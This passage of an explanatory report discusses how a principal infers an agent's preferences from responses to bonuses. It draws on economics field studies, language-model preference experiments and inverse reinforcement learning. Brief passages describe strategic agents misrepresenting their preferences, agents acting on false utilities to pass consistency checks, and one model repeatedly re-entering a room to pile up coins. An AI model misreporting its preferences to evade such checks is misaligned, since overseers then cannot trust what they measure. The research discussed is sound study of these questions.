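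The provider could instead collect the answers anonymously and estimate only the distribution of thresholds. No answer would then affect what anyone thinks of a particular patient, but the provider would again not learn individual thresholds.

The patient may also care about how each choice looks at the time, regardless of what the provider finally concludes. If being seen to take the pills is always worth 0.1 dollars to the patient, this amount is part of the option's utility, and the choices identify only the sum. To separate the two parts, the provider would need to compare choices the patient believes are private with choices the patient knows others can see.

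## What if the agent does not value the bonus as the principal assumes?

The basic model assumes that a bonus of 1 is worth exactly 1 to the agent. If it isn't, even an honest agent that never errs can mislead the principal, because the principal measures utilities in units of the bonus. The principal can still learn some things from the agent's choices, but how much depends on how the bonus affects the agent's valuation.

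### An unknown value per dollar

Suppose each dollar of bonus is worth λ to the agent, where λ is a positive number that the principal doesn't know. The agent takes the option with the largest u_i + λb_i. If it takes option i, then for every other option j

u_i/λ − u_j/λ ≥ b_j − b_i

This is the inequality from the basic model with u/λ in place of u. All the earlier methods still work, but they identify utility gaps only in dollars of bonus. An agent with utilities (0, 4, 3) and λ = 1 responds to every offer the same way as an agent with utilities (0, 8, 6) and λ = 2. If the agent also makes logit errors, the principal learns the spread of those errors only in dollars too.

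A principal that misjudges how much an agent values a dollar can still predict or steer that agent's choices just as well, because threshold bonuses and profits are both in dollars. But it can no longer compare agents. Suppose the higher level of adherence lowers patient A's wellbeing by 0.6 and patient B's by 0.4 on some common scale. A is poor and values a dollar at 3 on that scale, while B is rich and values it at 0.5. A's threshold bonus is then 0.2 dollars and B's is 0.8. A provider that used the thresholds to measure hardship would conclude that the higher level of adherence is four times as hard on B as on A, although it is harder on A.

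The unknown λ also affects how wide the bonus range must be. If the gap in utility is at most D, the range must exceed D/λ dollars. For D = 2, the range must exceed 4 dollars when λ = 0.5, compared with 2 dollars when λ = 1.

Although λ is unknown, the principal can compare how much the same agent values two kinds of bonus. If a patient needs 50 cents in cash or 80 cents in vouchers to take the same option, a dollar in vouchers is worth 62.5 cents in cash to that patient.

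### Measuring job preferences with random wage gaps

Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, used random wage differences in this way to measure how much pay workers would give up for better working conditions. They advertised call center jobs in 68 American metropolitan areas, and each applicant chose between two job descriptions. One was a standard Monday to Friday, 9 to 5 office job. The other had a different arrangement, such as working from home or a schedule that the employer sets a week in advance. One job paid the area's maximum wage, 16 or 19 dollars an hour, and the other paid 0 to 5 dollars less, with the difference drawn at random from 15 amounts.

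About 7,000 people made a choice. The main comparisons had between 608 and 694 applicants each.

| Arrangement compared with the standard job | Average amount applicants would give up, dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Option to work from home | 1.33 |
| Freedom to set one's own schedule | 0.48 |
| Freedom to choose the number of hours, up to 40 | −0.22 |
| Avoiding a schedule set by the employer | 3.41 |

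Each estimate divides the effect of the arrangement on applicants' choices by the effect of a dollar, so the unknown value of a dollar cancels out and the answer is in dollars. Mas and Pallais also found that women would give up more pay than men to work from home, which is what an employer setting wages needs to know. This doesn't show that women dislike commuting more than men do, since a dollar may not be worth the same to both.

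Many applicants did not read the descriptions carefully, and Mas and Pallais measured this in three ways. They showed some applicants two jobs that were identical except that one was marked unavailable, and 13.0 per cent chose the unavailable one. After the main choice, 13.3 per cent answered wrongly when asked what kind of schedule they had picked. An estimated 14.5 per cent chose the less attractive job even when it paid 5 dollars less. If inattentive people choose at random, half of them pick the sensible job, so more than a quarter of the applicants were inattentive.

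Let α be the share who pick the worse job through inattention. If a share Y of all applicants choose an arrangement, the share among attentive applicants is

(Y − α)/(1 − 2α)

With α = 0.145, the correction changes an observed share of 80 per cent to 92 per cent and one of 30 per cent to 22 per cent, but leaves 50 per cent the same. Inattention therefore hardly affects the median, but without the correction some applicants would appear to have extremely strong preferences.

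The experiment has two limitations. Nobody received the job they had chosen, because the real job combined the highest wage with flexible hours and remote work. Mas and Pallais found similar valuations in a nationally representative survey, but those choices were hypothetical too. Some estimates also lie outside the range of bonuses tested. In a separate comparison, applicants appeared willing to give up 6 dollars an hour to work 40 hours a week instead of 20, but the wage gaps never exceeded 5 dollars, so that estimate depends on the logistic curve that Mas and Pallais fitted to the choices.

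### A bonus whose value is not proportional to its size

The second dollar of a bonus may be worth less to the agent than the first. Suppose a bonus of b adds √b to the utility of any option, and the agent's utilities are (2, 1, 0). The threshold bonus is then 1 for option 2, since √1 = 1, and 4 for option 3, since √4 = 2. Option 3 is twice as far below the favourite as option 2, but a principal that treats the thresholds as utility gaps will conclude that it is four times as far below.

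The value of a bonus may also differ between options. For example, a patient may enjoy being paid for exercise but feel uncomfortable being paid for taking pills. In general, let option i with bonus b be worth u_i + f_i(b), where f_i is an unknown increasing function that equals zero when there is no bonus. The principal then cannot determine the utility gaps, even up to a common factor. The following two agents make the same choices whenever all bonuses are zero or more.

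| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's value | 3 + b_1 | 2 + b_2 | b_3 |
| Second agent's value | (3 + b_1)² | (2 + b_2)² | b_3² |

Whatever the offer, the second agent's values are the squares of the first agent's. Squaring doesn't change which of several non-negative numbers is largest, so both agents make the same choices and no offer can reveal which one the principal is facing. Yet without bonuses, the first agent's utilities are (3, 2, 0) and the second's are (9, 4, 0). The gap between options 2 and 3 is twice the gap between options 1 and 2 for the first agent, but for the second it is smaller (4 compared with 5).

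Both agents have the same threshold bonuses, 1 for option 2 and 3 for option 3. The principal can measure these by bisection as before, because a larger bonus still makes an option more attractive. If the principal offers a bonus on only one option at a time, the thresholds are all it needs to choose the most profitable bonus.

Thresholds are not enough to predict choices when several options carry bonuses. Suppose an agent has utilities (1, 0), values a bonus on option 1 at its face amount, and values a bonus on option 2 at half. The threshold for option 2 is 2, because the agent values that bonus at 1. If option 1 now carries a bonus of 1, the basic model predicts that the threshold for option 2 will rise to 3, but the actual threshold is 4. The principal therefore has to measure the matching bonus on option 2 separately for each bonus on option 1. With ten offers per bisection, doing this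 for 20 different bonuses on option 1 takes 200 offers instead of 10.

Some choices contradict even this weaker model. The patient in the earlier example, who accepted 0.3 dollars and then refused 0.5 dollars, cannot both have fixed utilities and value larger bonuses more.

### Bonuses that change the option

A bonus can also change how the agent values the option itself. Suppose a patient prefers the higher level of adherence by 0.1 because they take pride in looking after themselves. Payment removes that pride, which was worth 0.4. The patient takes the higher level without a bonus, refuses it with a bonus of 0.2, and accepts it again with a bonus of 0.4.

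A provider that tested only positive bonuses would find that the patient switches to the higher level at a bonus of 0.3 and conclude that they prefer the lower level by 0.3. This is correct for treatment with a payment, but the patient would have chosen the higher level without one, so the threshold bonus measures the patient's preference only when a bonus is attached.

If the model doesn't restrict how the agent's valuation depends on the bonuses, every record of choices is consistent with it. The principal then learns only what the agent does under the offers it has tested, and can't predict the agent's choice under any other offer without a further assumption, such as that the loss is the same for any positive bonus.

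### Fines for late parents

Economists use the term crowding out when a payment or penalty weakens a person's other motives. The best-known example is a field study of Israeli day-care centers, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents there came late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay after closing time. An earlier draft, *A Fine is a Price* (1998), describes counting late parents for four weeks and then introducing a fine for twelve weeks. Now I Know's *The Day Care Fine that Backfired* reports that the study covered ten groups of children and introduced the fine in six of them. Parents who were more than ten minutes late were fined 10 shekels per child, then about 3 dollars.

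In the basic model, a fine for arriving late is a negative bonus, so it should never make lateness more common. But when Gneezy and Rustichini introduced a fine, the number of late parents rose significantly, and it did not fall when they removed the fine. Neither an unknown positive value per shekel nor any other increasing function of the amount can explain this, so the fine must have changed something else about the choice.

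Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), who revisited the study, describe the usual explanation, which is that the fine turned the extra care into something parents could buy and so displaced their social reasons for being on time. For example, if guilt had deterred a parent as much as a 15-shekel charge would, and the 10-shekel fine removed that guilt, the parent would now have less reason to avoid being late. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that people can learn from a penalty. A parent who had been unsure how the center would treat latecomers might learn from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. In both cases, removing the fine need not restore the old behaviour, because the guilt may not return and the parent won't forget what they learned.

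The counts of late parents cannot distinguish between the two explanations. They also reveal little about individual parents. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) points out that the original study had only weekly averages for each center. The increase could therefore have come from a few parents who were late more often or from many who were late for the first time.

Fines do not always have this effect. When a French city began to fine parents for late pick-ups, the results after a year were contrary to the Israeli ones. The city had consulted parents, explained that late pick-ups burdened staff, and scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income. Any of these differences might explain the different results, so a principal cannot tell in advance whether a payment will crowd out other motives.

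### Stated rewards for language models

In similar experiments on language models, the reward is often just a sentence in the prompt, so it is unclear whether it is worth anything to the model.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game. Each model received as many points as the number it chose, and the prompt told it to maximise points. The prompt also said that choosing 3 would cause momentary pain. Keeling and colleagues varied the stated intensity of the pain from 1 to 10, or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", and ran each version 50 times. In a second experiment, the prompt instead said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

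On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was low and switched once it passed a certain level. For GPT-4o, each additional level of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 by about 80 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level, even though they always lost a point by doing so. Some results on the verbal scale were odd. For example, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

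The level at which a model switches is a kind of threshold bonus, showing how much stated pain outweighs one point in this game, but we don't know what either is worth to the model. The difference in points was always 1, so the experiment can't show whether a difference of 2 would outweigh twice as much pain. Training could also explain some of the choices. Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models avoided all pain because they were trained to avoid harm, and put points before pleasure because they were trained to follow the user's goal. They do not treat the choices as proof that a model feels anything.

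Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, used a virtual world of four rooms, each with 20 letters, instead of a single question. One room's letters were about topics the model had said it liked, and the other three rooms' letters contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. Three Claude models explored the rooms freely in ten sessions each. In ten further sessions, the preferred room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost 2. In another ten, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20.

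When entry costs were added to free exploration, the preferred topics' share of the letters read fell from 42 to 36 per cent for Opus 4 and from 55 to 28 per cent for Sonnet 4, and rose from 26 to 27 per cent for Sonnet 3.7. The prices hardly restricted the models. Each started with 200 coins and could have read everything for 42, because one entry gave access to all 20 letters in a room. Tagliabue and Dung nevertheless interpret the models' continued choice of the expensive room as a sign of a strong preference.

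The two coin schemes also test the basic model, although they weren't designed to. In both, entering the criticism room left the agent exactly 18 coins better off than entering the preferred room. If a coin had a constant value, the agent should have split its choices between the two rooms the same way under both schemes.

| Model | Letters per session with costs: preferred, criticism | Letters per session with rewards: preferred, criticism |
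|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

All three models shifted toward criticism when the coins were rewards, which suggests that they did not value gained and saved coins equally. However, each condition had only ten sessions, and the reward scheme also let a model earn unlimited coins by repeatedly entering a room. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins this way.

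Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. A model that ignores the coins may therefore care a lot about the letters, or it may not care about the coins. A model that collects them may just be assuming that the goal of a game with coins is to get as many as possible.

### Rewards that a model ranks highly

A principal could try to solve this problem by first asking the model which outcomes it prefers and then offering those as rewards. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this approach with seven models. They estimated each model's ranking of outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, from its choices between pairs. The rankings were coherent, and on average they predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing.

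The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Judges who did not see the promise compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. They preferred the first in 51.2 per cent of the decided cases, which was indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt directly told the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8 per cent of cases. The models could therefore have done better work, but the promised outcome did not lead them to do so.

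This shows that a high place in a ranking is no evidence that a promised outcome works as an incentive. The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed, or the ranking may have described only how they answer questions about outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman attached the rewards to success at a task, so a stated reward might still change a choice between options.

Another approach is to give the choice itself a real consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences* by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), 20 models had to carry out the task they picked. For instance, they could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Several models also strongly tended to pick an option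 because of its position in the prompt. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this bias separately.

This design doesn't rely on a made-up reward, but it also has no bonus, so it measures the strength of a preference only against the randomness in the model's choices. A principal could combine the two ideas by using work as a negative bonus, requiring the model to sort more and more words for the preferred option until it switched. The threshold would then be a real amount of work, although the principal still wouldn't know how much the model minded each additional word.

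### Rewards inside the model

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, instead of describing a reward. They recorded each model's activity as it read passages about good and bad feelings, and calculated the average difference between the two. They then had the model write about two meaningless "zones" and added a multiple of this difference to its activity while it processed the text about one of them. After switching the steering off, they asked the model to choose which zone to continue in.

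In one version, the model wrote all its text without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only when it processed the text again. The visible words were therefore the same in every condition, and only the stored results of the earlier computation differed. More positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. The effect was robust in five of the seven models.

Steering probably changes how the model represents the zone instead of adding a separate reward, even though the researcher controls its amount, as with a bonus. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. In a further experiment, the one model that Berg and Kaiser tested could apply or remove steering itself, and it didn't seem to seek positive steering. It regularly removed negative steering but added positive steering no more often than it chose steering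 when none had any effect. The principal therefore cannot measure the model's other preferences in units of steering.

### Three checks

The principal can test some of its assumptions by making additional offers. If the agent makes random errors, the principal has to compare how often the agent chooses each option rather than rely on single choices.

**Raising all bonuses by the same amount** should not change the agent's choice under the basic model. Suppose the agent has utilities (1, 0) and values a bonus of b at √b. With bonuses of (0, 1.5), option 1 is worth 1 to the agent and option 2 is worth 1.22, so it takes option 2. With bonuses of (2, 3.5), option 1 is worth 2.41 and option 2 is worth 1.87, so it switches to option 1. The principal can conclude from the switch that a dollar does not have a constant value to the agent. The principal should run this check on offers close to a threshold,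 because otherwise the choice may stay the same even when the value of a dollar varies. With bonuses of (0, 9) and (2, 11), for example, the same agent takes option 2 both times.

The check can also show that the agent values bonuses on different options differently, as in the example where a bonus on option 2 was worth only half its face amount. But it cannot distinguish the two agents whose values were x and x², because both respond only to the differences between the bonuses. It detects the patient's loss of pride only if the first offer has no bonuses. Raising both bonuses from 0 to 1 would make that patient switch to the lower level, but raising them from 1 to 2 would not change the patient's choice.

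**The principal can compare small and large bonuses to test whether a dollar has a constant value to the agent.** If it does, the smallest bonus that moves the agent from option 1 to option 3 should equal the smallest bonus that moves it from 1 to 2 plus the smallest that moves it from 2 to 3. The principal measures each of these with only the two options on the menu. The agent with utilities (2, 1, 0) that values a bonus b at √b needs a bonus of 1 for each small step, but 4 instead of 2 for the large step.

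The same comparison can reveal a fixed loss from being paid. Suppose an agent has utilities (3, 2, 0) and any bonus on an option makes that option less attractive by 0.4. Moving the agent from the first option to the second then takes a bonus of 1.4, from the second to the third 2.4, and from the first directly to the third 3.4. The two small steps add up to 3.8, which is 0.4 more than the large step, because the agent incurs the loss twice instead of once. A simpler warning sign is an agent that takes an option without a bonus but refuses it with a small one. The principal will miss this if it never offers a bonus of zero.

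**Choices after the bonuses end.** The principal should record the agent's choices without bonuses both before and after the experiment. If they differ, the agent's tastes, habits or beliefs may have changed, as seems to have happened with the parents who picked up their children late from day care, but the principal can't tell from this check which of them changed. The principal also needs a comparison group that never received bonuses, such as the day-care centres that had no fine, since people can change for unrelated reasons.

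If the agent's choices before and after the bonuses agree with each other but not with the utilities estimated from the bonuses, the bonus probably changed how much the agent valued the option only while it was in place. For example, the choices of the patient who lost pride suggest under positive bonuses that they prefer the lower level by 0.3, but they take the higher one without a bonus. The check would miss a loss too small to change which level the estimates show as the patient's favourite.

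| Problem | Raise all bonuses equally | Compare small and large bonuses | Remove the bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown but constant value per dollar | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Value not proportional to the bonus, same for all options | Detected near a threshold | Detected | Not detected |
| Value differs between options | Detected in some cases | Detected in some cases | Not detected |
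| Being paid makes the option less attractive | Detected only when starting from zero | Usually detected | Detected if it changes the favourite |
| Lasting change in tastes or beliefs | Not reliably detected | Not reliably detected | Detected with a comparison group, if it changes the favourite |

An agent that deliberately acts on false utilities can pass all three checks, and so can one that values every dollar at 3 units of utility. To compare the hardship of two patients, the provider would need information from outside the experiment, such as their incomes, and an assumption about how income affects the value of a dollar.

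## Does the method work for sequences of decisions?

A patient who skips the pills this week may feel worse next week, so the choice depends on more than this week's comfort and this week's bonus. The basic model leaves out such effects because it treats each offer separately. When choices have lasting consequences, the principal can still learn a lot about the agent's utilities from its responses to bonuses, but more than a single additive constant remains unknown.

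### A model with states

The standard model for sequences of decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states, such as feeling well or feeling ill, and takes one of several actions. It receives a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward that comes t steps later counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

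A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Its return from a state is the expected discounted sum of all rewards when the agent starts there. The agent follows a policy with the highest possible return from every state.

The principal knows the transition probabilities and γ, but not R. It adds a bonus b(s, a) to each state-action pair, then observes which action the agent takes in each state. If there is only one state, the actions are the options of the basic model and R is the utility vector.

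### When two rewards are indistinguishable

A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight on the reward for taking action a in state s is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a in s, which depends on the policy and the transitions but not on the rewards. So if R and R′ are two possible reward functions and F = R′ − R, any policy's return under R′ is its return under R plus its return under F.

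If, from any given starting state, F gives every policy the same return, then F never affects which policy is best, whatever the bonuses, so the principal cannot distinguish R from R′.

If F gives one policy a higher return than another from some state, a single offer can separate the two rewards. (This argument and the patient example below are original.) Let the bonus on every pair be minus the average of R and R′. An agent with reward R then has total reward −F/2, and an agent with reward R′ has total reward F/2. The first agent therefore picks a policy with the lowest return under F, and the second picks one with the highest, so their policies differ.

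The principal doesn't know R, so it can't construct this offer deliberately. But slightly different bonuses also separate the two agents, so random bonuses will eventually separate them. If all rewards lie in an interval of length D, a bonus range of width D is enough. An action's consequences may add up over many steps, but the bonuses add up too, so the range doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence. As with a single choice, learning can be slow when the range is no wider than D.

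### The hidden potential

Let Φ(s) be the return that an undetectable difference F adds from state s. If the agent takes action a there, this amount consists of F(s, a) now and the discounted amount from the next state onward:

Φ(s) = F(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)]

The expectation is over the next state after taking a in s. Rearranging gives

F(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

Conversely, any function Φ produces an undetectable difference in this way. The amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next, so every policy's return from s changes by Φ(s).

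Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied such terms as a way to modify a reward without changing the optimal policy. They proved that adding the difference in a potential function between two states never changes the optimal policy, and that any other addition may change it unless one assumes more about the process. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, writes the added term with the opposite sign, as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but this makes no difference because Φ is arbitrary.

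Φ has one value for each state, so the principal cannot determine |S| of the |S||A| numbers in the reward. With 100 states and five actions, bonuses identify 400 of the 500 numbers. With one state, the formula gives F = (1 − γ)Φ for every action, which is the additive constant of the basic model.

We choose a reference action in each state, the counterpart of option 1, to describe what the principal can learn. The principal can always choose Φ so that the reference actions have a reward of zero. The reward of any other pair (s, a) is then how much more the agent would get by taking a once in s and the reference actions afterward than by taking the reference actions from the start.

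The principal can find each of these numbers by bisection. It varies the bonus on one pair and uses large penalties to deter the agent from every other non-reference action. At ten offers per number, 400 numbers take 4,000 offers. The bonuses may have to be large, because each number includes later consequences and can be as high as D/(1 − γ), or 10D when γ is 0.9.

### Two patients with the same responses

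Suppose a patient feels either well or ill, and each week either takes pills or skips them. Taking them makes the patient well the next week, and skipping them makes the patient ill. Let γ be 0.9. Patient A values a week of feeling well at $1 and dislikes a week of pills as much as losing $1.30. Patient B doesn't mind being ill and dislikes a week of pills as much as losing $0.40.

| | Well, skips | Well, takes pills | Ill, skips | Ill, takes pills |
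|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A's reward | 1.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −1.30 |
| Patient B's reward | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Difference | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.90 |

The difference is of the undetectable kind, with Φ equal to 1 when the patient is well and 0 when the patient is ill. For example, a patient who is well and takes the pills will be well again next week, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.10. If the patient starts out well, the difference adds 1 dollar to the return whether the patient always takes the pills or always skips them.

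The two patients therefore respond the same way to every offer. Both skip the pills without a bonus, and both take them if the provider pays more than 0.40 dollars a week. For patient A, the pills cost 1.30 dollars now and bring health worth 1 dollar next week, or 0.90 dollars in today's terms. The provider can learn only the net loss of 0.40 dollars.

Random errors in the agent's choices would not reveal more about its utilities. If the agent applies the logit formula to the long-run values of the actions in its current state, a potential raises all those values by the same Φ(s), so the odds between the actions stay the same.

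A further assumption could narrow the possibilities to one reward, but that reward might be wrong. For example, if the provider assumed that patients care only about their health, it would conclude that both patients value a week of feeling well at −0.44 dollars. This reward explains all their choices perfectly, even though patient A likes being well and patient B is indifferent.

### Teaching a policy on a budget

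The hidden potential doesn't matter if the principal only wants to change what the agent does in the same environment, a problem researchers call policy teaching. This is because rewards that differ only by a potential require the same payments.

In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) consider a principal that wants an agent to follow a target policy. The principal can attach a bonus to each state but can't punish the agent. Its budget limits the expected discounted total it would pay if the agent followed the target policy from the starting state. If the principal knew the agent's reward, it could use a linear program to find the cheapest bonuses that would lead the agent to follow that policy.

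If it doesn't know the reward, it proceeds by guessing:

1. It watches the agent without bonuses and keeps all rewards that are consistent with the observed policy.
2. It picks one of these rewards for which some affordable bonuses would make the target policy best, and offers those bonuses.
3. If the agent follows the target policy, the principal stops. Otherwise it removes every reward that can't explain the agent's response and guesses again.

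If no affordable guess remains, the principal knows that it can't teach the target within its budget.

A wrong guess rules out more than a single reward. The principal chooses bonuses that would make the target action better than any alternative by at least ε in every state. If the agent still does something else, its reward cannot be very close to the guess either. Zhang and Parkes show that the principal can rule out all rewards that differ from the guess by less than

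δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

in every state. Since only finitely many boxes of this size fit into the set of possible rewards, the procedure must end.

The principal can finish much sooner if it always guesses the centre of gravity of the remaining set. Each failure then removes at least 37 per cent of the volume, and the number of rounds is at most

|S| · log(R_max/δ) / 0.459

where R_max is the largest reward possible in absolute value. With R_max = 4, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, this is about 16 rounds per state, or 1,640 for 100 states. The convergence is called logarithmic because the rounds grow with the logarithm of the number of boxes.

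The guarantee requires a finite number of states and actions, a known limit on the reward, and a reward that stays the same between rounds. The agent must also plan optimally and ignore the effect of its behaviour on later offers, and the principal must see its full policy. Zhang and Parkes expect that mild violations of the assumptions about the agent will not cause major problems.

The exact centre of gravity is hard to compute, so the principal can instead use the average of random points from the set. With high probability the bound remains logarithmic, but even this approximation may be slow when there are many states. Zhang and Parkes therefore propose a heuristic that needs only a linear program. It looks for a guess far from the edges of the remaining set, with bonuses that would make the target policy clearly best. In a simulation where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange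 the links on a website in a certain way, the heuristic needed about ten rounds on average for up to 100 states.

That is far below the theoretical limit, partly because the principal can stop as soon as the agent follows the target policy, even if the principal still knows little about the agent's reward.

*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends the method to principals that observe only part of the policy or care about only some of the agent's actions. It also considers strategic agents. According to a footnote in the 2008 paper, an agent that thinks ahead may misrepresent its preferences, but a simple rule can still teach it the target policy if the agent is patient enough and the budget large enough. By contrast, patience made the problem harder for a principal that wanted to learn the agent's true utilities.

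### Choosing which behaviour to pay for

Often the principal wants the best policy it can induce within its budget, rather than a particular policy. Zhang and Parkes (2008) show in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* that this problem is NP-hard even when the agent's reward is known, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the agent passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. Taking an item lowers the agent's utility by the item's weight and raises the principal's utility by the item's value. The principal has to compensate the agent for every item it wants taken, so the principal's budget corresponds to the bag's capacity. Finding the best payments would then solve the knapsack problem.

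When the agent's reward is unknown, the principal keeps track of the best policy it has induced so far. It guesses only rewards under which an affordable offer would improve on that policy by some minimum amount. If the agent responds as predicted, the principal has found a better policy. If not, it can rule out the guess. When no such reward is left, the best policy found so far is within that minimum amount of the best policy the principal could reliably induce.

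Zhang and Parkes tested the method on a simulated child walking home from school. The child prefers to go to the park and stay there, while the parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. In most cases the parents can afford to pay for coming home after a visit to the park, but not for coming straight home. The best heuristic took fewer than seven rounds on average to find the best affordable policy and establish that nothing better was possible. The tests covered up to 16 states, with ten random cases for each size. Computation time grew quickly with the size of the problem. With the reward known, finding the best payments took about 20 seconds for 16 states and four to seven minutes for 20.

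In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), the principal instead wants to steer the agent away from certain forbidden actions and accepts any permitted policy. Despite this greater freedom, finding even a nearly optimal change to the reward is also NP-hard.

Bonuses on states cannot induce some policies, however large the budget. Suppose an agent in one of two states can either stay or move to the other. Bonuses on states cannot make it strictly prefer staying whichever state it is in, because the first state would have to be better for the agent to stay there, and the agent would then want to leave the second. Bonuses on actions solve this, because the principal can add a bonus for staying in each state.

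The principal may also be able to change the transitions. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) compares this to fitting safety wheels to a child's bicycle. Promising sweets might make the child try harder but wouldn't help the child learn to ride.

### When a learnt reward fails in a new environment

The hidden potential matters once the transitions change. Suppose the provider has learnt that its patient needs $0.40 a week, and it records patient B's reward, the simplest reward that fits. It then introduces a cheaper drug that makes the patient well only half the time.

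The recorded reward still implies a threshold of 0.40 dollars. That is correct for patient B, who doesn't care about the drug's effect. For patient A, the pills now bring only 0.45 dollars' worth of health in today's terms, so the threshold rises to 0.85 dollars. A provider that offered 0.50 dollars would be offering patient A too little, even though its predictions for the old drug were perfect.

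In general, let F be the difference between the agent's true reward and the recorded one, with potential Φ. In the new environment, F has the same effect on the agent's choices as an additional reward of

γ(E_new[Φ(s′)] − E_old[Φ(s′)])

for taking action a in state s. For patient A and the weaker drug, this is 0.9 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.45. The error is zero if the new environment leads to the same states with the same probabilities, and small if the transitions change only a little. But the same small change in transitions can also cause a large error if Φ varies widely between states.

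*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses such ambiguities in general, characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in a given environment and comparing what different kinds of data can reveal. Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on how the principal wants to use the reward. For predicting responses to new bonuses on the old drug, patient B's reward works as well as the true one.

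### What a second environment reveals

The failure of the recorded reward is also informative. Suppose the provider offers bonuses for taking a pill the patient knows is ineffective. Patient A now needs 1.30 dollars, while patient B still needs 0.40. From patient A's two thresholds, the provider can work out that A's dislike of the pills is 1.30 dollars and that the health they bring is worth 0.90 dollars today, or 1 dollar next week.

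A difference between two rewards stays hidden in both environments only if it can be written as a potential term in each of them:

Φ_1(s) − γE_1[Φ_1(s′)] = Φ_2(s) − γE_2[Φ_2(s′)]

for every state and action. In the example, only constant potentials satisfy these equations. The provider can therefore determine the whole reward up to an additive constant, which leaves one number out of four hidden instead of two.

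Cao and colleagues found that observing behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, can identify a reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this as a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transitions, which an analyst can check before collecting any data. The rank is the number of independent equations in the system the matrix represents, and the condition holds when the only solutions to that system are constants.

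A second environment helps only if it changes the right transitions. Suppose the patient also prefers summer to winter. No choice of pills affects the season, so this preference never influences the patient's behaviour under the old drug, the new drug or the ineffective pill. The provider can't learn the preference from any of these environments, but doesn't need to unless it plans to offer something that does affect the season, such as a winter trip to a warmer country.

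### Choosing the environment instead of the bonus

An observer that can freely change the transitions may not need bonuses. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and lets the observer design a series of environments and watch the agent in each.

The observer first looks for the best and worst states. It pairs the states and, in each one, lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. Each experiment tests all pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The observer finds the worst state in the same way.

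In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The observer varies α by bisection until the agent is indifferent. If the best state counts as 1 and the worst as 0, the state is worth 1 − α. The bisections for all the states run in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of 0.001, about 24 experiments are enough, seven to find each extreme state and ten for the bisections.

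This method measures rewards in probabilities, so it can't determine their scale. An agent that gains 1 from the best state accepts the same gambles as one that gains 100. A reward of zero in every state also remains possible, as it always does without bonuses.

Most observers can't set transitions at will. Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who must choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes that differ only in their walls. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The first maze doesn't show whether a second square, y, is also worth something to the agent. In other mazes, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent can remain on either square, nothing else has value and γ is 0.8, then y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, as much as x.

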